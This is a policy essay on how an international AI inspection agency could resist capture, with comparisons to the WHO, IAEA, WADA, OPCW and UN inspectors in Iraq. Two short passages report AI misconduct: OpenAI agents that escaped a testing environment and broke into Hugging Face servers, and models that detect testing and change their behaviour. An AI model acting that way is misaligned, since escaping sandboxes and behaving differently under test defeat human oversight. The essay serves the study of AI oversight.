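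The leaked data and the video suggest a secretariat that was too friendly with one company. But a company that controlled the Authority would not have needed to bypass it. The bigger danger for an AI agency may be the one Stone described, that a powerful state can offer companies a way to avoid the agency's oversight. A developer facing a harsh inspection could ask its government to leave the treaty, and the agency might soften its findings to prevent that.

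### Evidence from AI policy

Nobody can yet study how companies influence an international AI inspector, so researchers have studied national policy instead. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, none with people then working for developers of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions governments discuss. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

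Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or harms innovation, and conduct that was unlawful or disputed under existing laws such as copyright. But a company that argues against a rule has not necessarily changed it. The count measures how often reporters described behaviour that could lead to capture, so it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

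Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. If companies overwhelm officials with technical information, their submissions to regulators should contain a lot of it. The researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses.

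AI companies therefore don't seem to capture regulators through public comments alone. But the study counts citations, so it would miss a company that changed an official's mind with one unsupported sentence. Companies may also leave the paperwork to their trade associations, which cited over three times as many legal sources as the companies did. Tran and colleagues note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, where its arguments may leave less of a record.

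Other groups could capture an AI agency too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, among others. These groups might press a central regulator to hold back useful systems in the name of safety.

### Inspectors who need an invitation

A few companies hold the leading models, much of the computing power needed to test them, and most of the people who understand them. These companies are also hiring experts from the fields in which AI might do harm. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a specialist with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. The international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons has 193 member states, but it cannot require an AI company to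 share the results of such a specialist's tests.

Government evaluators are in a similar position. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only if the companies let it. They could withdraw access at any time, and as of early 2026 no British law let the institute demand information or stop a release (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Rost rates the institute's power to correct AI systems as "failing", though that is one researcher's judgement.

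Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its models have a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an institute has found a serious fault in one model, and the company's next model is due in two months. If the institute publishes a harsh report, the company may not let it test the next model. A mild report makes that less likely, and the evaluators can tell themselves that they will do more good if they keep their access.

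Even evaluators who get in often see less than the company's own testers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting testing hours by their quality:

effective hours = hours worked × independence × access.

Independence and access each have a maximum score of 1. Mehta suggests, as placeholders, an access score of 1 for testers who can examine everything inside a model and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions and read the answers. A fully independent team that works 1,000 hours with the lowest access then contributes 200 effective hours. A company team with full access and an independence score of 0.25 would contribute 250 in the same time. Letting the outside team retrain the model as part of its tests would raise its access score to 0.7 and its contribution to 700 effective hours.

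### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows that access to employees can matter as much as access to models. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access.

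About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not say what they were.

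Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. They write that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

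Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. But an employee who saw a colleague lose his job after working with an evaluator would probably say less to the next evaluator, whatever the reason for the dismissal. The example agency would lose information in the same way.

The letter expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four organizations that would place assessors inside the company. Researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was narrower than Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve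 OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

Some of Apollo's other terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would be worth copying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

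### Allies with something to hide

The World Food Programme's allies were mostly charities that shared its goal of getting food to hungry people. An AI company wants its model on the market, and it will support the inspector only as long as the inspector agrees to that.

Lall's measure of autonomy cannot detect this difference, because it counts a company's money the same as a charity's. An agency that took half its contributions from AI companies would score half a point higher than one that took them all from governments, and Lall's results would predict that it would perform slightly better.

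Companies could still help the inspector in some disputes with governments. Anthropic, after its quarrel with the Pentagon, might well support an international inspector whose findings the US government could not dictate. But that support would be least reliable when the inspector was examining Anthropic. The inspector could accept a company's help against a government openly, for example by publishing the company's evidence of interference, while refusing private favours that it might later have to return.

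### What might keep companies at a distance

Universities and civil society groups are the obvious substitutes. Tran and colleagues' results suggest they would bring more documented evidence than companies do. But they may also depend on the industry for research money, computing power or future jobs. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Few universities or campaign groups will ever be offered that much, but smaller offers can influence them too. Such allies should help most if there are many of them, in different countries, each with its own right to see the agency's evidence.

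A legal right of access would address the weakness that Rost found in Britain, but its effect would depend on the details of each member state's law. The law should let inspectors interview any employee without the employer's approval. If a company dismissed someone within a year of such an interview, it should have to give the agency its reasons in writing. This would put a dishonest employer's explanation on record while placing little burden on honest employers. Inspectors with full legal access could still miss a danger because, as Rost points out, recent models can often detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

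Published methods would make it harder for the agency to favour a company quietly, because outsiders could ask why it had dropped a test or accepted a weak result. But if the agency published the test questions too, developers could train their models to answer them. It could instead publish each test's purpose and scoring rules, and release the questions once it had replaced them. Each report should also list anything the inspectors asked for but did not get.

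### An inspector with too much power

The more access inspectors have, the more harm they could do with it. The file containing a trained AI model may be worth billions of dollars, and a thief can copy it, unlike a stockpile of uranium. The example agency would employ staff from nearly 190 countries, and some of their governments would badly want that file. An inspector might also sell a company's research plans to a competitor, or threaten the company with delays to get what she wanted. A company may resist inspection because it has something to hide, but it may also reasonably fear theft.

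The ban on chemical weapons offers a partial answer, called managed access. During the most intrusive inspections, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms, which the inspectors choose, but it must then try to answer their questions in some other way. Inspectors at an AI company could work in a locked room on the company's own machines and take away only their results. Mehta proposes a standard reporting form, based on the disclosures banks make, that would cover a model's capabilities and security without revealing trade secrets.

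Every rule that protects secrets also gives a company a way to hide a breach. A company that decides what is confidential can black out the most damaging pages, but letting the inspectors decide would require the company to trust them with all its secrets. The treaty could give the decision to a small panel of engineers and judges who work for neither side. The panel would have to rule within ten days, because a dispute over one paragraph could otherwise delay a warning until after the model's release.

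## Whether control of the money brings control of the work

An oversight body needs money to pay its inspectors, even if they have a legal right to enter data centres, and the theories of failure disagree about who should provide it. Principal-agent theorists count the budget among governments' main tools for disciplining an agency. They expect an agency to do more of what its member governments want if those governments can stop funding it.

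Lall agrees that governments can control an agency's work through its funding, and thinks this is the problem. When governments supply all the money, they can block work they dislike by cutting the budget, attaching conditions or threatening to do either. An agency therefore needs other sources of income. But for an AI inspectorate, those would mostly be AI companies, and anyone who fears capture by industry would rather take the governments' money. Barnett and Finnemore's theory suggests that the source of funding matters less, since staff with settled habits may keep to them whoever pays.

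### What each kind of money allows

Members decide together how to spend their assessed dues. Donors can earmark a voluntary gift or make it a core gift, which the organization may spend as it likes. A fee is the price of a service, such as a safety test. A levy is a charge on an activity or asset, such as a data centre, and the owner owes it even if no inspector visits.

Suppose an agency gets 40% of its budget from dues and 60% from earmarked gifts. One state pays 22% of the dues and 30% of the gifts. Its dues make up 8.8% of the budget (0.40 × 0.22) and its gifts 18% (0.60 × 0.30), so it supplies 26.8% of the total. It alone decides what the 18% is for, while it shares the decision about the 8.8% with every other member.

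That 18% may change the agency's work a lot or not at all. If the agency already planned to spend 25% of its budget on tracking AI chips, a gift of 18% for chip tracking frees the same amount of dues for other work. But if all the donors together give 45% for chip tracking, the agency has to spend 20 percentage points more of its budget on it than it wanted, and rearranging dues can't fix that. The state can also threaten to withdraw the whole 26.8%, which puts pressure on work it has never paid for.

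### The World Health Organization

In the 1970s dues supplied three-quarters of the WHO's revenue, according to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023). In the early 1980s members stopped raising dues faster than inflation, and in 1993 they stopped adjusting them for inflation. Dues covered 25% of the programme budget by 2010–11 and only 12% by 2020–21, when the pandemic brought in a lot of extra money. Donors earmarked about 90% of their voluntary contributions throughout that decade, and in 2021 the WHO signed 1,300 agreements with them. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, a review of reform proposals, lists ending the freeze on dues among the ideas that rich donor countries in particular had not accepted. These countries could afford higher dues but apparently preferred to give money with conditions on its use.

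In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise dues until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. The core budget excludes polio and emergency appeals. WHO (2025) announced the second of two 20% increases in May 2025. Health Policy Watch put dues at 40% of the new core budget, but the published amounts suggest about a third. The WHO originally expected $1.15 billion in dues for 2024–25. A 20% rise brings that to $1.38 billion, and the new core budget is $4.2 billion. The same dues would have been 26% of the $5.3 billion budget that members first planned, so much of the progress towards the target comes from shrinking the budget.

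The budget shrank mainly because the United States left. In 2022–23 the country gave about $218 million in dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary money, most of it earmarked, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*. President Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2025, and his administration declared it complete a year later. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), the WHO questions whether a member can leave without paying what it owes.

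At the end of March 2025, the WHO had funding for 96% of its core budget but faced an operating deficit of 581 million dollars. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) attributes this mismatch mainly to earmarks. Work on universal health coverage had 108% of its planned money, while work on health emergencies had 62%, and managers could not move the surplus. This is the same problem as in the chip-tracking example, on a large scale. The WHO used its flexible money to fill some of the gaps, but it didn't have enough to fill them all, and the American withdrawal had just removed about 260 million dollars of expected dues.

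Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, reports that the WHO had cut its staff by 9.4% by December 2025 and expected the cuts to reach nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Its outbreak response reserve had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million. The WHO collected only 70% of its dues, leaving $184 million unpaid for 2025 alone. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* adds that donors had tightened their conditions, so earmarked money made up 91% of voluntary contributions.

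Earmarks clearly affect what the WHO spends money on. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the Gates Foundation gave the WHO 5.5 billion dollars between 2000 and 2024, and that almost 60% of it went to eradicating polio. The paper it covers concludes that such grants skew the WHO's priorities, and BMJ Group names non-communicable diseases and health systems among the neglected areas. However, member states adopted polio eradication as a goal in 1988, before the foundation existed. Spending on the last few cases of a disease will also look wasteful by any measure that counts only current illness.

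*One step forward, one step sideways?* reports that WHO spending in Africa and the Western Pacific favoured infectious diseases over other causes of death and disability, and that voluntary contributions were more skewed than the regular budget. This suggests that donors widened an existing imbalance, though the article cannot show what the WHO would have done with more dues.

There is much less evidence that donors change what the WHO's experts conclude. *Evidence uptake is only part of the process* draws on interviews about the WHO's malaria programme, which got over half of its operating budget, as well as funding for key posts, from one philanthropic organization. Staff and outsiders, including people from donor organizations, said that donors had no direct influence on policy, though one described how they might influence it indirectly. Few people in their position would admit to direct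 influence. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* describes cruder pressure, with large contributors actively opposing guidelines on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes.

Earmarks may also make an organization worse at its job, whether or not they change its priorities. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg argue in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* that donors who limit how an organization uses their money may weaken its performance. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* summarizes research in which a rise of 30 percentage points in the earmarked share of funding was associated with weaker management, and earmarked projects performed worse on average than others. Some of the causation could run the other way, since donors have more reason to attach conditions when they distrust an organization's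 managers.

The choice of work affects an inspectorate's conclusions more than a health agency's, because inspectors can only find breaches in the places they visit. If a government gave the example agency 20 million dollars for inspections in China, those inspections would be politicized even if every report were honest.

### The nuclear inspectors

From the mid-1980s, the IAEA's members allowed its regular budget no real growth for almost two decades, although it had more and more nuclear material to check. The board approved a real increase in 2003, mostly for safeguards, the inspections that verify that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Developing countries tend to value the agency's technical assistance more than its inspections, and they have usually wanted the two to grow together, so hiring more inspectors tends to require more spending on assistance as well.

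Voluntary contributions filled some of the gaps. They helped the IAEA rebuild the ageing laboratories near Vienna that analyse inspectors' samples, a project costing about 80 million euros. They also paid at first for the extra inspections in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the agency expected to cost 9.2 million euros a year. In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, then its director-general, warned members that the money for monitoring an earlier interim deal would run out within weeks, and he had to ask them for more, although the sum was very small compared with what the governments had at stake.

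Even so, funding the inspectors did not give governments control of their findings. The United States supplies about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In 2017 and 2018, as the Trump administration denounced and then left the Iran deal, the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments. The inspectors in Iraq in 2003 did not give Washington the findings it wanted either. In both disputes other powerful members took the inspectors' side, which must have helped them resist the pressure. An inspectorate might find that harder if its largest funders all wanted the same answer, as the United States and China might.

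### Two paymasters for anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules on drugs in sport and checks that national bodies apply them. It gets half of its core funding from the Olympic movement and half from governments, and the two sides share the seats on its board. This arrangement is supposed to prevent either side from controlling the agency.

In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. Chinese officials blamed contaminated food in a hotel, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) did not appeal. When the press revealed the case in 2024, American officials accused WADA of failing to enforce its own rules. The US government then withheld its dues for that year, about $3.6 million, or roughly 6% of WADA's budget. The Olympic movement matches governments' payments dollar for dollar, so a missing contribution can cost WADA up to twice its amount.

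WADA stood by its handling of the case despite the pressure, and the United States lost its place on the executive committee for not paying. A Swiss prosecutor whom WADA had asked to review the file found no favouritism towards China, though critics objected that WADA had picked its own reviewer. The New York Times also reported that China had given nearly $2 million beyond its required dues since 2018. Nobody has shown that this money influenced anything, but it gave WADA's critics a suspicion that was very hard to disprove. The example agency could avoid such suspicion by refusing extra gifts from any country with an open case.

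WADA's model would work badly for AI. The Olympic movement wants clean sport, but it also sells the events that a doping scandal would damage. If AI companies supplied half of an inspectorate's budget and held half the seats on its board, they would have the same mixed motives and far more money at stake.

### When the inspected pay

Lall's results favour organizations that earn some of their own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets more than 90% of its revenue from fees for international patent and trademark applications. In 2012 it emerged that WIPO had sent computer equipment to North Korea and Iran without consulting its members. A UN sanctions committee found no breach. American legislators were furious but had little leverage, because WIPO barely needed US dues. Its fees had protected it from interference, as Lall would hope, but had also given it room for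 the slack that principal-agent theorists would fear.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, is a closer comparison than WIPO, which does not inspect the companies that pay it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return it has accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the strict definition of capture with Moss, and two other colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, the fees bought faster decisions, which patients also wanted, rather than approval. An AI inspectorate that charged for each test would probably face the same demand for speed, since a developer can lose its lead if it is delayed by a month.

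Leading American AI companies are about to go further and choose their own examiners. On 3 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

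An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong when inspectors are paid by those they inspect, and how to reduce the problem. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

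The study changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. But they suggest that industry money does less harm when the company under inspection cannot choose who receives it. The six AI companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the auditors. The benefit would probably be smaller than in Gujarat. There are few qualified AI auditors, so each would soon be assigned to the same company again. It is also much harder for a second team to repeat a judgement about a model's safety than a reading from a chimney.

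### Paying for the example agency

**A levy on large data centres.** Suppose the example agency needs 400 million dollars a year and the world has 40 gigawatts of large AI data centres (both figures are invented). A levy of 10 million dollars per gigawatt would cover this, and it would be tiny next to the tens of billions of dollars each gigawatt costs to build. Governments could no longer cut off the agency's money through its annual budget. A company also could not use its payments to reward a lenient inspector, because it would owe the same amount whatever she found.

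But the agency's income would then grow with the industry it might have to restrain, and its managers could hesitate to report something that would stop construction. The levy would also make the agency dependent on one government. Roughly three-quarters of the money would come from the United States, in line with its share of AI computing power, and Congress could forbid companies to pay. Iraqi oil revenue could finance the UN's inspections in Iraq because the Security Council controlled the money, and nobody will have that kind of control over American data centres. A levy should therefore supply perhaps a tenth of the budget.

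If members fixed their dues for four years at a time, a government could not propose a smaller budget the month after a harsh finding. However, an agency that did careless work would also keep its income for up to four years. Fixed dues don't guarantee payment either, as the WHO's collection rate shows. The treaty could reserve board seats for members that have paid a year in advance, but this would not always work, since the United States gave up its place at WADA rather than pay.

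**A reserve fund.** If the agency held six months of spending in reserve, it could replace the money from the largest payer in the earlier illustration, which supplied 26.8% of the budget, for about 22 months (6 ÷ 0.268). That is long enough to finish open cases and find other payers, so a sudden threat to withdraw would be much less frightening. But a reserve can also encourage members to pay late, because they know the agency can manage, and let managers put off cuts they ought to make. It can also be nearly empty when it is needed, as the WHO's outbreak reserve was when Ebola returned in 2026. The example agency should use its reserve only to replace money that a member has withheld, and members should have to refill it on a fixed schedule.

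**A cap on any one payer's share.** The WHO capped each member's share at 22%, but the cap covered only dues. A cap of 15% on each payer's share of all income would do more to prevent capture by one state, foundation or company, but it would also leave the agency with less money. If the largest payer in the illustration had to cut its share to 15% and nobody else gave more, the budget would fall from 100 to about 86.

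Payers would also look for ways around a cap. Iwunna and colleagues note that the Gates Foundation also funds partnerships such as Gavi, and they did not try to trace money that reaches the WHO indirectly. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* explains that the foundation, set up in 2020, seeks money from companies and wealthy people whom the WHO cannot approach directly. So the example agency would have to count money by its original source. If it counted levies as coming from the host country, a levy supplying a tenth of the budget would put the American share at 7.5% before the United States paid any dues.

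All four measures would be nearly useless if a donor could still pay to have a rival inspected. The agency could accept gifts for laboratories, computers and training, but it should pay for every inspection from dues or the levy. No payer should be able to choose which country or company is inspected.

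## Whether staff can be independent of their governments and former employers

A government that is not allowed to pay for an inspection of its rival could still lend the agency the inspector through a secondment. A seconded person works for the agency, but a government or company still employs them, pays their salary and expects them back.

Theories of why agencies fail conflict over who should choose their staff. Principal-agent theorists see choosing staff as one way governments control an agency, and Heldt and colleagues found slack mostly where the staffing rules favoured the secretariat. Lall's results weigh against giving governments that choice, since the staff a government lends to an agency give it another way to interfere. People who fear capture by industry care more about where inspectors used to work and where they hope to work next. Barnett and Finnemore's theory gives reasons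 to worry about officials who never leave.

### The international civil service

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the ban on those weapons, has almost the same rule in its treaty. Staff who work under such rules are international civil servants and owe their loyalty to the organization.

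Loyalty to an international body is hard to expect from staff whose own governments pay much better. In the 1920s the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, therefore adopted the Noblemaire principle, under which pay must be high enough to attract citizens of the country with the best-paid civil service. The UN takes this to be the United States, and tries to keep its professionals' take-home pay 10 to 20% above that of comparable American federal officials. Staff from rich countries then have little need for extra pay from their governments. Staff from poor countries may earn several times what they could at home, which can make them nervous about offending anyone who could get them dismissed.

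Article 101 of the UN Charter requires the UN to put competence and integrity first when it hires, but also to recruit from as many parts of the world as it can. Geographical balance helps an inspectorate because a Chinese developer could dismiss a harsh finding by five Americans more easily than the same finding by a Brazilian, a Kenyan, a Korean, a Pole and an American. But most people who can evaluate a frontier AI model live in a handful of countries, so the example agency would find it harder than most to combine competence with geographical breadth. Governments also tend to treat posts as belonging to their country, and some reject individual inspectors, as Iran has done with the IAEA's.

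### Two weapons commissions in Iraq

The UN has tried both kinds of inspector in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries.

In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Three years later the Washington Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to listen to Iraqi commanders talking to their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that the Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation against Iraq's security services. The newly reported one was worse for UNSCOM, because it had nothing to do with banned weapons and the commission had not known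 about it. A White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

By then Iraq had stopped cooperating, and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The spying reports made it very unlikely that UNSCOM would return. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

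Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, set out the new staffing rules in a plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April. Most staff would be UN employees bound by Article 100. Outside specialists would train with the commission, wait on a roster and receive UN contracts when Blix called them up. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with his express approval. Governments could still give the commission intelligence, but they were to get none back, and only Blix and one other officer received what they sent, according to the Washington Institute.

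The change came with a loss of experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. The Arms Control Association reported worries that without UNSCOM's institutional memory, the new inspectors would be worse at spotting discrepancies in Iraq's declarations.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists among the inspectors' finds 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty warheads that could have carried chemical weapons. The inspectors also oversaw the destruction of 72 missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. They found no chemical or biological weapons. But they held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested with Iraqi scientists, and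 Blix reported that the long list of unanswered questions had not got shorter. He told the Security Council that nobody should conclude from missing paperwork that the weapons existed, though he could not rule it out. The United States treated the same gaps as evidence of concealment and invaded, but found no stockpiles.

UNMOVIC's staff deserve credit for their restraint, but the two commissions differed in much more than their employment contracts. UNMOVIC had a stronger right of access under a Security Council resolution of November 2002, and Iraq faced invasion if it refused. UNMOVIC also had far less left to find. The UN panel had concluded in 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, and UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors were largely responsible for that. Secondment therefore did not stop UNSCOM from disarming Iraq, but it helped to destroy the trust that UNSCOM would have needed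 to continue.

Putting every inspector on a UN contract would not have stopped a technician from hiding an antenna in donated equipment, either. The example agency would face a similar risk if it accepted free testing software from a government whose intelligence service wants a copy of a rival's model. Engineers from several countries should examine every tool before an inspector takes it into a data centre, and the agency should not use any tool whose maker won't allow that.

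### The removal of José Bustani

An inspector with the right contract still depends on a chief who can resist pressure. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states re-elected him by acclamation, a year early, for a term due to run until May 2005.

In late January 2002 the United States began trying to remove the head of the OPCW. It first joined Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in asking Brazil to arrange his quiet departure, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002). When that failed, it asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. The motion needed 28 votes and got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions.

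The United States then called a special session of all the member states. The US paid 22% of the budget and had hinted that it would withhold the money if Bustani stayed. On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the motion passed with 87% although only a third of the 145 members had voted for it.

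The American case against Bustani was about his management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, accused him of overspending in 2000, making arbitrary personnel decisions and giving the Council poor information during a financial crisis. The State Department added that the OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed a budget too small for the work.

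Mahley also read out what he said was a private offer from Bustani to let Washington choose an American as his deputy if it called off the special session. By Mahley's account, Bustani made the offer on 5 April, the same day he wrote to every member's foreign minister that no director-general should depend on the whims of a few large contributors. If Mahley quoted the offer fairly, Bustani was willing to trade away some of the independence he was defending in public.

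Many people suspected that Bustani was really removed because of Iraq. He wanted Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the American government was making its case for war. Avis Bohlen, a former deputy to John Bolton, who led the State Department's campaign against Bustani, told the Associated Press in 2005 that this had made Bolton decide Bustani "had to go". Bolton had called Iraq "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's job, and he still insisted in 2013 that Bustani was removed for incompetence, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Both explanations could be true, because a government that wants to remove an inconvenient official will look for bad management, and a young organization short of money will usually have some.

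Ordinary staff came under pressure too. Mills (2002), in *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, describes Mahley briefing the OPCW's American employees that March. He reportedly told them that the United States was prepared to bring the organization down, and that it would try to provide a "soft landing" for them if the OPCW closed. The account is unofficial and seems to be unconfirmed. But such a promise would give an employee good reason to stay on friendly terms with her government, whatever her contract forbids.

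Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not a staff member, and that his dismissal was a political decision which no court could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's term early was an administrative decision, even if the motives were political, and it called the stated reasons "extremely vague". It reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organization whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to every political change. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence.

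The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros for the injury to him and 5,000 euros in costs. Bustani had not asked for his job back. The members had chosen an Argentine successor, Rogelio Pfirter, a year before the ruling (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

The judgment gave later heads of organizations a precedent to cite and restored some of Bustani's reputation. It came too late to affect inspections in Iraq, which the United States had invaded four months earlier. It was also no deterrent, because the OPCW had to pay the 50,000 euros. If the money came out of the ordinary budget, the American share was about 11,000 euros.

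The example agency's treaty should set the rules for dismissing a director-general in advance. It could list the grounds for removal, send the charges to three judges from countries without a large AI industry, and then require the votes of two-thirds of all members. At the OPCW, dismissal would then have taken 97 votes instead of 48. These rules would also make a bad manager harder to remove, so the judges should be able to suspend the director-general on full pay while they hear the case. A single seven-year term, with no re-election, would give the director-general fewer reasons to make private offers.

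### Seven years and out

The OPCW also limits how long other staff may stay. Since 1999 nearly all its professionals have had to leave after seven years, although translators and interpreters are exempt. The limit makes it harder for a department to settle into habits that nobody questions, and it regularly opens posts to countries that hold few. But at least one professional in seven leaves each year, and even if everyone serves the full term, the average employee has been there for only three and a half years.

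Member states have repeatedly made exceptions to the seven-year limit. In 2011 they let the director-general keep some verification and inspection staff beyond it until April 2016. The OPCW decision called this "a one-time measure", although it modified an exception made in 2006. The OPCW (2023) later conceded that the limit might hamper the secretariat's work, and allowed up to ten people at a time to stay for up to three extra years.

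A proposal to rehire former staff failed that year. Some delegations feared that it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). Former staff come mostly from countries that already had posts, so rehiring them for their experience also restores the old mix of nationalities. In March 2025 the members accepted a limited version. The OPCW may now employ up to 20 returning staff at once, normally after a gap of three years, and each may serve one more term of seven years (OPCW, 2025).

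The recent OPCW exceptions are much safer than the one in the late safety test, which slowly became the rule. Each has a cap, an annual report to the members and a review date. The Council will review the rehiring rule in 2027.

The limit can also weaken independence, though less obviously. Inspectors who must leave after seven years will spend the last two looking for another job, and their most likely employers are their own government and the industry they inspect. The Anthropic job advertisement that Sofi described asked for at least five years' experience, which many OPCW inspectors reach shortly before they have to leave.

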